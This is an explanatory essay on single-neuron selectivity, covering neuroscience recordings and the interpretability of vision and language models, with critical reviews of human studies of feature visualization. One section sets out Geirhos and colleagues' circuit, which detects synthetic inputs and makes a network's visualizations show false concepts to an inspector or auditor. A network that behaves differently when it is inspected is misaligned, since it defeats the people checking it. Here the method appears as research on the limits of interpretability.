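# Single-unit selectivity analysis in vision and language models

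## What does it mean to say that a single neuron is selective?

Single-unit selectivity analysis is the study of an artificial neural network one neuron at a time. A researcher runs many images or passages of text through a trained network and notes which of them make a chosen neuron respond strongly. The goal is to describe in ordinary words what the neuron responds to, such as curves, dog heads, or French text. Most of the methods and most of the disputes come from neuroscience, where physiologists have recorded from single brain cells for about a century.

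A neuron is selective if some inputs drive it much more than others do. This is a modest claim and fairly easy to check, but people tend to draw stronger claims from it. They move from "this neuron responds mostly to faces" to "this neuron stands for faces", and then to "the network recognises faces by means of this neuron". Neither of the stronger claims follows from the one before it, and neuroscientists have argued about both since the 1960s. Much of that argument also applies to artificial networks, once it is clear what counts as a neuron in them.

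### Units, activations and output vectors

An artificial neuron, or unit, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what a unit will respond to, so researchers have to find out afterward.

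Convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, arrange their units in channels. Each channel has one small grid of weights, which slides over the image (or over the output of the layer below) and produces a number at every position. By convention, researchers treat the whole channel as one unit, and they usually summarise its map of numbers by the highest or average value. If they use the highest value, a curve in the top left corner of an image gives much the same activation as the same curve in the bottom right, whatever the channel has learned.

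The transformer, the design behind today's language models, works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads this list and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately, and a "neuron" in a language model normally means one hidden unit of an MLP layer. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 768 numbers in each token's residual stream and 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 MLP layers.

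Let x be the stream at one token. Unit i has input weights wᵢ and a constant bᵢ, and its activation is aᵢ = f(wᵢ · x + bᵢ), where f is the simple function. It also has an output vector vᵢ, a second set of weights that has the same length as x and stays fixed after training. The layer adds a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … to the stream, with one term for each unit. For example, suppose x = (1, 0, 2) and a unit has input weights (0.5, −1, 1) and constant −0.5. The sum is 0.5 + 0 + 2 − 0.5 = 2, so the activation is 2. If the output vector is (0, 3, −1), the unit adds (0, 6, −2), and the stream becomes (1, 6, 0). This example omits the rescaling that real models apply to the stream before it enters the layer.

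A transformer neuron's input weights determine when it is active, and its output vector determines what its activity adds to the residual stream. Selectivity concerns only the input side, so describing a neuron as one that "responds to French text" doesn't specify what it contributes to the stream. In many models the activation can also be negative, in which case the neuron adds its output vector with the sign reversed. A strongly negative response may therefore matter as much as a strongly positive one.

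### Tuning curves and invariance

The classic example of a selective neuron comes from the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. In *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from several hundred cells while shining spots and bars of light into the cats' eyes, and studied forty-five of the cells for two to nine hours each. Most cells responded only to light on a small patch of the retina, called the cell's receptive field. Light raised the cell's firing in some regions of this patch and lowered it in others. One cell fired strongly to a narrow vertical slit of light but did not respond to a horizontal slit through the same spot. As the slit turned towards the vertical, responses appeared and rose rapidly to a maximum.

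Hubel and Wiesel explained this by the layout of the cell's receptive field, an upright excitatory strip with inhibitory flanks. A vertical slit lay along the strip and missed the flanks, whereas a horizontal slit covered a little of the strip and much of the flanks, so the two effects cancelled. The cell behaved roughly like a weighted sum with positive and negative weights, which is also what an artificial unit computes before it applies its activation function.

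A tuning curve plots the cell's responses against one property of the stimulus, here the angle of the slit. The firing rates below, in spikes per second, are invented.

| Angle from vertical | 0° | 5° | 10° | 20° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly tuned cell | 20 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Broadly tuned cell | 20 | 19 | 18 | 14 | 6 |

The narrow cell's response drops to half its maximum after a turn of about 7 degrees. This is consistent with *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962), which reported that a turn of more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it. The broad cell's response falls that far only after a turn of more than 50 degrees. Both cells have the same preferred stimulus, so labeling each cell by its best stimulus alone would give them the same label and miss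 that the broad cell responds to nearly every slit.

A neuron is selective for the stimuli that drive it and invariant to the changes in a stimulus that leave its response the same. Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 recordings show that a cell's invariance can't be predicted from its selectivity. Of 303 cells, they classed 233 as simple, meaning that a map of excitatory and inhibitory regions predicted their responses, and 70 as complex. One complex cell was selective for orientation and tolerant of position. It responded to a horizontal slit but not to round spots of any size. Its response did not depend on the slit's exact position within the receptive field as long as the slit was horizontal, although the cell fired when the light went on in the lower half of the field and when it went off in the upper half.

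A claim that a cell responds to a particular thing requires both selectivity and invariance. A cell that fires at one photograph of a face, but at no other photograph of the same face, is extremely selective, yet its response probably has little to do with whose face it is. If a cell fires at everything, it is perfectly invariant, but its firing carries no information about the stimulus.

### Gnostic units and grandmother cells

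If cells early in the visual system respond to edges, cells at later stages might respond to corners, then noses, then faces, and finally one particular face. *Grandmother cells* (2016) credits the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski with the first explicit version of this idea, in a 1967 book. Konorski proposed it seriously and used the term gnostic units for cells that fire only in the presence of a specific object or category.

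The term "grandmother cell" began as a joke that Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told his students about a brain surgeon whose patient wanted to forget an overbearing mother. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* recounts that the surgeon removes several thousand neurons related to the concept of the mother, the patient wakes up with no notion of her, and the surgeon moves on to look for the cells for "grandmother". The magazine dates the telling to 1969, while Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, dates it to 1967. Lettvin's surgeon had to remove thousands of cells, but "grandmother cell" came to mean one neuron that responds to only one person or object and by itself signals its presence. The single-cell version is far easier to ridicule, and for decades people used the term mainly to do so.

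In 1972 the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow stated the general outlook more carefully in *Single Units and Sensation*, as five "dogmas". The first is that understanding nervous function requires looking at interactions between cells, and at nothing coarser or finer. The second is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. In a later one, Barlow ties perception to a small selection of high-level cells, each standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. The phrase "small selection" matters because it puts Barlow between two extremes.

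In a local, or localist, code, each object has its own unit, so ten units that can each be on or off can represent ten objects. The grandmother cell is the purest case of this code. In a distributed code, each object corresponds to a pattern across all ten units, with any number of them on. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, but the state of one unit means little without the others. A sparse code allows only a few active units per object. With exactly three on at a time, ten units give 120 patterns.

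A distributed code can represent more objects than a local code with the same number of units, and the difference is enormous once there are thousands of units. But a local code is easier to read, because two objects seen together simply activate two units. In a dense code, the two patterns overlap, and the result may look like the pattern for something else. Sparse codes have much of both advantages, which is one reason so many people came to defend them. They also make single-cell studies harder to interpret, since a cell in a very sparse code will look exactly like a grandmother cell on any short list of test pictures.

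### The Jennifer Aniston cell

The best-known recordings in the field show this problem throughout. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight epilepsy patients in whom surgeons had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The surgeons chose the electrode locations solely on medical grounds, and the electrodes reached the hippocampus and neighbouring parts of the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. In a morning session, each patient saw around ninety pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview. The team noted which pictures had made a cell fire, found three to eight more pictures of each of those subjects, and showed them later that day, six times each, for one second at a time.

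The team recorded 993 units over 21 sessions. Only 343 were single cells, and the other 650 were groups of cells whose spikes the team could not separate. Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average each of these responded to 2.8 per cent of the pictures it was tested on.

One cell in a patient's left hippocampus fired in response to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, but to none of the other pictures in a set of 87, including those of her with Brad Pitt. It averaged almost five spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after one of the seven pictures appeared, against a background of nearly none. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in her Catwoman costume (though not to other Catwomen), and the written words "Halle Berry". A face and a written name share no visual features, so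 what this cell tracked was not visual in any ordinary sense. Units in the image-and-text network CLIP have since shown something similar. In a third recording, several cells recorded together responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient also took to be the Sydney Opera House.

Of the 132 responsive units, 51 were invariant by the team's test, which compared the pictures of one subject with 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. Eight units responded to both an individual and that individual's name.

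Quian Quiroga and colleagues nonetheless declined to say that they had found grandmother cells. Some of their units responded to more than one individual or object. Half an hour of testing covers a tiny part of everything a person can recognise. And finding an effective picture so quickly suggested that each cell had more than one. A rough calculation shows the force of this last argument. If a patient knew 10,000 people, places and things, and each cell responded to exactly one, pictures of ninety different subjects would include a given cell's target less than 1 per cent of the time, and about nine of 993 units would respond. The team found 132. The calculation favours the argument, because the 10,000 is a guess, the team favoured familiar subjects and repeated those that had already worked, and many of the units pooled several cells. Even so, the gap between nine and 132 is hard to explain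 if each cell responds to only one thing.

Later observations supported this caution. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston cell also fired to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a cell that responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. *A theory of the brain* describes one cell that responded to both the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, and another that responded to both a spider and a snake. The two things in each pair are clearly related, whereas the preferred inputs of a polysemantic unit in an artificial network appear unrelated.

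It is also unclear what such cells do. *Grandmother cells* points out that the medical literature contains no reported case of a patient who lost only the ability to recognise one highly familiar object. If recognising one's grandmother depended on a single neuron, the death of that neuron should occasionally produce such a case. The argument is weaker against Lettvin's thousands of scattered cells, because no stroke would destroy only those. Quian Quiroga and colleagues themselves note that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. The Aniston cell may therefore have had more to do with remembering Jennifer Aniston than with seeing her.

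### Can a cell stand for one thing and respond to several?

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in *Psychological Review* in 2009 that a neuron can represent one thing even if it also responds to others. Units behave this way in the localist models that psychologists had been building for years. In a model of reading, the unit for a word becomes partly active when a similarly spelled word appears. It still represents only its own word, because the model identifies a word by whichever unit is *most* active. On this view, localist models predict a cell's weak response to a co-star such as Lisa Kudrow, and the highly selective cells in the recordings are hard to reconcile with models in which every unit helps represent nearly everything.

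David Plaut and James McClelland, who had both helped to build distributed models of that kind, replied in 2010. They thought Bowers defined distributed codes too narrowly, because a distributed code can be sparse, and a sparse code also predicts highly selective cells. They also asked what makes a unit the unit for one thing if it responds to many things to different degrees. The modeller decides this in a hand-built model, but nobody has labelled the cells in a brain. Bowers answered within the year and called their models biologically implausible in the title of his paper.

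Plaut and McClelland seem to have the stronger argument about recordings. Both sides predict cells that respond strongly to one thing and weakly to its relatives, so finding more of them does little to settle the dispute. Bowers's criterion is whether the rest of the system uses the cell's activity as a sign of one thing, which a list of preferred stimuli cannot show. An artificial network has no labels either, unless one counts the units of its final layer. But researchers can trace every connection in it and switch off any unit, which nobody can do with a patient.

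### Mixed selectivity

Studies of animals performing tasks raised a different challenge, because many neurons in the frontal parts of the brain respond to several aspects of a task at once, such as what the animal sees and which rule it is following. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) define this as mixed selectivity in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*. Physiologists used to treat such cells as a nuisance. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues used recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task to argue that the mixing is useful, provided it is nonlinear.

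An example with four shapes shows why nonlinear responses are useful. Let c be 1 for red and 0 for black, and s be 1 for a circle and 0 for a square. Suppose a downstream cell must fire for red circles and black squares but not for red squares or black circles. This is impossible if every neuron that feeds into it responds to colour alone, to shape alone, or to a plain sum such as 2c + 3s. Any weighted sum of these responses gives the red circle and black square the same combined total as the red square and black circle, so the first two cannot both score higher than the other two. Adding one neuron that fires only to red circles, with response c × s, makes the task possible, because 1 − c − s + 2cs equals 1 for the two wanted shapes and 0 for the others. Geometrically, the responses of the original neurons place the four shapes on a flat plane, and the nonlinear neuron moves the red circle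 off it. Neuroscientists say that the representation has become higher-dimensional. Rigotti and colleagues found that this dimensionality collapsed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes.

In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined how common mixing is across the brain, using recordings from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. *Nature* published the finished study in July 2026, and SciTechDaily reports that it covered more than 14,000 neurons. All the mice did the same task, turning a wheel to move a pattern from one side of a screen to the centre for a drop of water. For each neuron, the team estimated how strongly its firing depended on eight variables, including the side and contrast of the pattern, the mouse's choice, the reward, licking and whisker movement. These eight estimates gave each neuron a position in an eight-dimensional space.

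If neurons came in specialised types, the points would form clumps. But clustering software finds clumps in any cloud of points, so the team compared each region with artificial data drawn from one smooth cloud with the same average and spread. Only the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and part of the primary area for touch were more clumped than the artificial data. Clumping decreased steadily from sensory regions towards those involved in decisions. "We're not saying that there are no specialized neurons," said Stefano Fusi, one of the senior authors, who called such neurons exceptions in a release from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*.

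Posani and colleagues tested whether neurons fall into groups with similar profiles, so a "specialist" neuron in their study need not respond to only one thing. Even in the primary visual area, one group's profile combined the side of the pattern, its contrast and the animal's choice. The statistical model accounted for only about 16 per cent of the variation in firing on average. The analysis was also limited to eight variables from one task, so it could not have revealed a mouse neuron's preference for a very particular sight.

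*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) tested selectivity over about as wide a range of inputs as any study has, though only for vision. The team studied 438 neurons from the macaque's V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 from V4, an intermediate one. Because a monkey can't view a million pictures, they built a "digital twin" of each neuron, a deep network fitted to predict the neuron's recorded responses, and ran 1.2 million photographs through it. A language model took captions of the fifteen photographs with the highest predicted response and wrote a short description of what they shared. An image generator then made new pictures from the description, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

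For 96.1 per cent of the neurons in each area, the best new picture drew a response above the 95th percentile of responses to ordinary photographs. Random photographs, which the team rotated, shifted and resized in the same way to suit each neuron, did so for fewer than 9 per cent. The V1 descriptions were about edges and their orientation, consistent with Hubel and Wiesel's findings. Those for V4 combined shape, colour and texture, and one described a glossy, round, eye-like form. Neurons with a steady background rate also had pictures that *suppressed* them. Words captured these pictures just as well in V4, where 97.6 per cent of such neurons fell below the 5th percentile, compared with only 56.6 per cent in V1.

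These numbers are striking, but they have a few limitations. The top 5 per cent of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000 photographs, so a description can pass the test and still be much vaguer than the fifteen pictures it came from. The team kept only neurons that their twins predicted well and dropped nearly half of the recorded V4 cells, possibly the less tidy ones. No monkey saw the generated pictures, and Lad and colleagues call an experiment on live animals an essential next step.

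The generalist neurons reported in mice hardly conflict with the describable specialists reported in macaques, because the two studies varied different things. Lad and colleagues recorded in visual areas and varied only the picture, while Posani and colleagues varied what the animal was doing and showed it almost nothing to look at. A neuron with a clear visual preference may also fire more when the animal is moving or expects a reward. Lad and colleagues do make one general point against earlier sceptics, that a neuron can look uninterpretable merely because nobody has tried the right picture on it. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had raised the opposite problem with their own cells, since a neuron can seem to respond to only one thing if nobody has tested the other things that activate it.

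## How do researchers find the inputs a unit prefers, and can the images be trusted?

Quian Quiroga and colleagues only had time to show each patient pictures of about ninety people, places and things. A researcher can run a million photographs through an artificial network, record every unit's activation for each one, and get the same numbers when repeating the test. Anyone who has the network's weights can also calculate how a small change to any pixel would alter a unit's activation, and use this to build a strongly activating image from scratch.

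Both methods produce pictures that look like explanations, and for about a decade people judged them mostly by eye. Since 2020, several groups have tested the pictures in experiments with human subjects. The photographs did fairly well and the synthetic images rather badly, though both reveal less about a unit than they seem to.

### Ranking a dataset

The simpler method is to sort all the images in a dataset by the unit's activation. The top few, often nine, are the unit's maximally activating examples. The usual dataset is ImageNet, whose training set holds about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. For a convolutional channel, the ranking depends on whether the researcher uses the average or the highest value in the channel's activation map. The average favours photographs where a pattern fills the frame, while the highest value also picks out those where the pattern appears clearly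 but only once, in a corner.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, listed the drawbacks of judging a unit by the images that activate it most. It isn't clear how many images to keep or how to work out what they have in common, and often only part of an image is responsible for the activation. The last problem is the most serious. If a unit's top nine images all show dogs' faces, the unit may respond to whole faces, eyes, fur or noses. These nearly always appear together in photographs, so adding more photographs of dogs does little to show which one the unit responds to.

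### Building an image from noise

Erhan and colleagues proposed doing without the dataset. Write a(x) for the unit's activation on an image x, with the network's weights held fixed. They looked for

x* = arg max a(x), over all images with ‖x‖ = ρ,

which means the image with the highest activation among all images of the same overall strength ρ. Some limit of this kind is necessary. If a unit computes a plain weighted sum, doubling the brightness of an image doubles the sum, and there is no best image.

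For a unit in the first layer, the answer follows directly from the weights. Suppose a unit receives only two pixels, with weights 3 and 4. Among inputs of length 1, (1, 0) gives an activation of 3, (0, 1) gives 4, and (0.6, 0.8) gives 5, which is the maximum. The best input is a scaled copy of the weights. Deeper units have no such formula, so the researcher has to search by gradient ascent:

1. Start from an image of random pixels.
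2. Calculate the gradient ∂a/∂x, which gives, for every pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.
3. Move the whole image a small step that way: x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, where η sets the size of the step.
4. Rescale the image to the fixed strength, and repeat until the activation stops rising.

Erhan and colleagues tried this on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural photographs 12 pixels wide. For the units they checked, they started from nine random images, and most led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them because a deep unit's activation can have more than one peak.

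Unrestricted gradient ascent fails on the much larger networks that came later. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, tried it on GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as Inception V1. The resulting images were full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns, yet the units responded strongly to them. They connect these patterns with adversarial examples, which are images with small deliberate changes that cause a network to misclassify them. They don't claim to fully understand why the patterns form, but one cause seems to be the way such networks shrink an image from layer to layer. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the others once. The pixels it covers twice tend to have larger gradients, so each step of the ascent adds a faint checkerboard pattern to the image.

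The general remedy is to change the objective to a(x) − λR(x), where R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural and λ sets its weight. One common penalty is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. It is very high for a checkerboard and low for a smooth gradient, but it also penalises sharp edges, which are among the things that units respond to. Olah and colleagues got better results from three other changes.

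Before every step, Olah and colleagues' program shifted the image at random by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A drawing of an ear still works after a one-pixel shift, but a fine pattern that relies on exact alignment with the network's filters does not. The program also adjusted the image's Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels, on a scale that gave coarse and fine waves equal weight. These coefficients are the strengths of the waves that add up to the image, from broad ones that make one side lighter than the other to fine ones that alternate at every pixel. Adjusting them leaves the peaks of the objective where they were but changes the direction of the steepest climb, so the ascent tends to build large shapes first. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether this only speeds up the search or also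 steers it to different peaks.

The third change was needed because one image shows only one peak. Their program generated several images at once and added a diversity term to the objective, which rewarded differences in texture and style between the images. For one GoogLeNet unit, the single optimised image had eyes and downward curves, and seemed to show the top of a dog's head. The diverse set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, but they all had the texture of fur. The top photographs were consistent with this, since they included a spoon of about the right colour and texture. However, the diversity term can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. A later variant, faceted feature visualization, steers the images towards chosen kinds of content.

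For another unit, the diverse images showed cats, foxes and cars. A better optimiser would not reduce these to a single subject, and such units later became a major problem for the approach.

### What the top images leave out

The nine photographs that most activate a unit, out of 1.28 million, are about seven in a million, and optimisation aims for an input that activates it even more strongly. Neither method shows how the unit responds to other inputs, and those responses may be most of what matters to the layers that receive its output.

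Suppose that, out of a million photographs, a unit has an activation of 10 on 100 pictures of dogs' heads, 2 on 50,000 pictures of carpets and blankets, and zero on the rest. The top nine pictures all show dogs' heads. But the dogs account for a total activation of 1,000 and the carpets and blankets for 100,000, so a researcher who looked only at those nine would see none of the pictures that produce about 99 per cent of the unit's output. The label "dog-head unit" would describe only its strongest activations. Top examples have misled researchers about the language model BERT in a related way.

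The remedy is to sample images across the unit's whole range of activations. A researcher divides that range into, say, ten intervals, draws random images from each, and checks how many fit the proposed description. Ideally, the person checking doesn't know which interval each image came from. If "dog head" fits 95 per cent of the images in the top interval but only 3 per cent of those in the middle, the description fits only the unit's strongest activations. The intervals should have equal widths. Intervals with equal numbers of images are nearly useless for a unit whose activation is zero on most photographs, because almost all the intervals would contain only zeros.

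Only a dataset of photographs lets researchers look across the whole spectrum of a unit's activations. Olah and colleagues count this as a big advantage over optimisation, which gives one extremely positive example and perhaps one extremely negative one.

### Can people predict what a unit will respond to?

A picture that explains a unit should help a person predict the unit's response to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on Inception V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit on one side of a screen and nine that activated it least on the other. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant had to pick the one that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half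 the time.

In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images made by the method of Olah and colleagues. With ordinary photographs, which the team had included only as a baseline, they chose correctly 92 per cent of the time, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, they were close to chance. A second experiment, with 23 people, found a wider gap in the same condition, with 72 per cent correct for synthetic images and 91 per cent for photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, the figures were about 64 and 73 per cent. People who knew the technique did no better than people who didn't. Participants scored only slightly higher on units that the team or Olah and colleagues had picked out as easy to interpret than on random ones.

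One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the question is about other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people usually want to know how a network behaves on natural images, which seems right. A better defence of the synthetic images is that this task doesn't test their main claimed advantage. Olah and colleagues had argued that optimisation separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. Participants can pick the right photograph without making that distinction, for example by noticing the grass behind a dog when the unit responds only to the dog.

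Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore designed a task to test whether people understand what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more strongly. The team recruited 323 people online and kept the data of 250 who passed all the quality checks, fifty for each kind of reference image. Two of the experimenters also did every trial.

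Participants were about 67 per cent accurate whether their reference images were synthetic, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot. People who saw no reference images reached 60 per cent, presumably because they guessed that the main object mattered. A fixed rule of leaving the main object uncovered would have scored 63 per cent. The two experimenters beat the online participants by only 1 to 6 percentage points.

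This is fairly damaging to the claim about causes, at least for human readers of the images. But the test is coarse. A square of that size may cover both a dog's eyes and its muzzle, in which case someone who knows that the unit responds only to eyes has no advantage over someone who thinks it responds to faces. Accuracy also varied a lot between units, and participants tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects.

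### Do larger and newer models have clearer units?

Larger networks have more units available for each thing they represent, so the units of better networks might be easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using the task in which people pick between two photographs. They compared nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, including two trained on 400 million images rather than about one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units.

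All nine models scored around 80 per cent with photographs as references, and none was clearly better than GoogLeNet, by then almost a decade old. The newest designs did slightly worse. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every model. Synthetic images were more helpful for a network trained to withstand adversarial changes than for its ordinary version, which fits the idea that such changes make synthetic images less helpful.

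The same study may offer the best evidence about the extreme tail. For two of the models, the team kept the reference images but drew the two test photographs from less extreme positions, beginning with the 99th percentile, where a photograph still activates the unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 photographs do. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. It generally fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, and the units that were easiest at first did not reliably stay easy.

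Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair, which it might be if a unit behaved differently at its highest activations than at lower ones. They found that the activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate bump at the top, and concluded that the test was fair. This is weak evidence, since activations could also taper off smoothly as the images changed from dogs to carpets in the invented example. But if the test was unfair for that reason, the top images were a poor guide to the unit's ordinary behaviour, which is the original worry about them.

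A control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) cast doubt on these results. It repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the exact middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Accuracy should have dropped to 50 per cent, but it was 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 participants). Participants could still see the weakly activating references, so they could find the answer by elimination. If those images all showed corn, the photograph with corn in it was probably the wrong answer.

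In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80. But ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is more than 26 above its own, so the order reverses. Colin and colleagues ran the control on only two of the nine models, which leaves the rest of the ranking uncertain. The broader finding, that the models differ little and that size brings no obvious gain, doesn't depend on a three-point gap. Elimination also doesn't explain why photographs beat synthetic images, because photographs still did better when Borowski's participants saw no weakly activating references.

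Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that participants cannot solve by elimination. In one, a participant studies examples and then clicks on the place in a new photograph where the response should be strongest. For every model, clicking on a spot of average activation scores 50 and clicking on the strongest spot scores 100. In the other, the participant describes in words what the examples share. The team analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, trained on category labels. The other four were foundation models, trained for general use on images alone or on images with captions. The larger supervised model scored 86 on the clicking task, while the four foundation models, all of about the same size, scored between 71 and 80. Participants' descriptions were most confident for DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score.

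This is now the most careful comparison of how readable vision models are, but it isn't a test of single units. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set, and showed participants the preferred images of these directions. Their reason was that individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Their claim that readability has no connection with a model's performance also rests on six models, too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship. They did find that readability was related to how tightly a direction's response concentrates in one part of the image. Concentrated responses were easier to describe, and also easier to click on, as one would expect. The 2023 study had looked for something similar across single units and found no reliable link.

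The 2023 team estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed an automatic interpretability index to replace human raters. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, then introduced a score that replaces the participant's judgement with a computed measure of how similar two images look. According to Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score reproduces the 2023 ranking of models. This agreement counted strongly in the score's favour in 2024, but it has been a mixed recommendation since the control experiment, because the score has probably also reproduced the distortion that elimination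 caused in the ranking.

### Can a network be altered to show false images?

A visualization need not be related to how the unit normally works, although the human tests are based on the assumption that it is. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by altering Inception V1 so that its visualizations changed completely while its behaviour on photographs stayed almost the same.

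Their method is a small circuit of six units. Let F be an existing unit that responds to feathers and D one that responds to donuts. The team added a unit E, trained to output 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant k, the other three units amount to

B = max(0, D − kE),
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E)),
A = B + C.

If k is 1,000 and a photograph of a feather gives F = 12 and D = 1, then B is 0 and C is 12, because E is 1. A is therefore 12, exactly what the original feather unit would have produced. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D, and gradient ascent on A produces an image of a donut. The trick works because the ascent starts from noise, and E easily distinguishes the image at every step from a photograph.

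Geirhos and colleagues used one such circuit for each unit in the last layer, which let them shuffle all the visualizations or make them show the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent, because E occasionally made mistakes. Their second method needed no classifier. Synthetic images usually produce much higher activations than any photograph does, so the team added a term that is zero throughout the natural range and takes effect only above that range. This made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

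A company could in principle use this trick to deceive an outside auditor, but Geirhos and colleagues think this may rarely be plausible. They present the trick mainly as proof that visualizations need not reflect a network's behaviour. So they also examined an unaltered Inception V1. They fed the visualization for each class, such as "cat", back through the network and compared the resulting activations in every layer with those from photographs. A score of 1 means that the visualization resembles photographs of cats as much as these resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of pizza do. The score stayed near 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

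They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. This goes a little too far. The comparison covers all the units in a layer, including those that respond to the grass and sofas around real cats. An image that isolated the cause of an activation would leave out the grass and sofas by design, so some of the mismatch may be a sign that the method is working. But this reasoning can't easily explain a score near zero in layers whose units respond to parts of objects, because an image with recognisable ears and whiskers ought to activate the units for ears and whiskers.

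The last argument from Geirhos and colleagues is mathematical. Suppose a visualization method works perfectly and finds the images that activate a unit most and least, along with the activation on each. They prove that, without further knowledge of the unit, no rule for predicting its activation on another image has a better guarantee than always guessing the midpoint of those two activations, which can be wrong by as much as half the range. This holds whether the unit is an arbitrary function or belongs to a neural network trained in the ordinary way.

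Two units can have identical visualizations and still respond differently to other inputs. Suppose an input has two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and one unit computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ while the other computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualizations are identical, but on the input (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. This example depends on how the inputs are limited. Under the fixed strength that Erhan and colleagues imposed, the two units would have different best inputs, each proportional to its own weights. That solution works only for units that compute plain weighted sums, which units deep in a network don't.

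### What defenders of the method can still claim

The theorem shows that a visualization cannot guarantee any prediction about a unit, because some unit with the same visualization would defeat it. It does not establish how often trained networks contain such units. Participants in Borowski's experiments chose correctly 72 to 82 per cent of the time from synthetic images of mostly random units, well above their accuracy without images, so the images are informative about those units' strongest responses. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the method is useful, but recommend it for forming hypotheses rather than confirming them, and always together with photographs from a dataset. Olah and colleagues had said in 2017 that visualization alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding. Their fur unit illustrates the recommended practice, since the optimised images suggested a description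 and the photographs then confirmed it.

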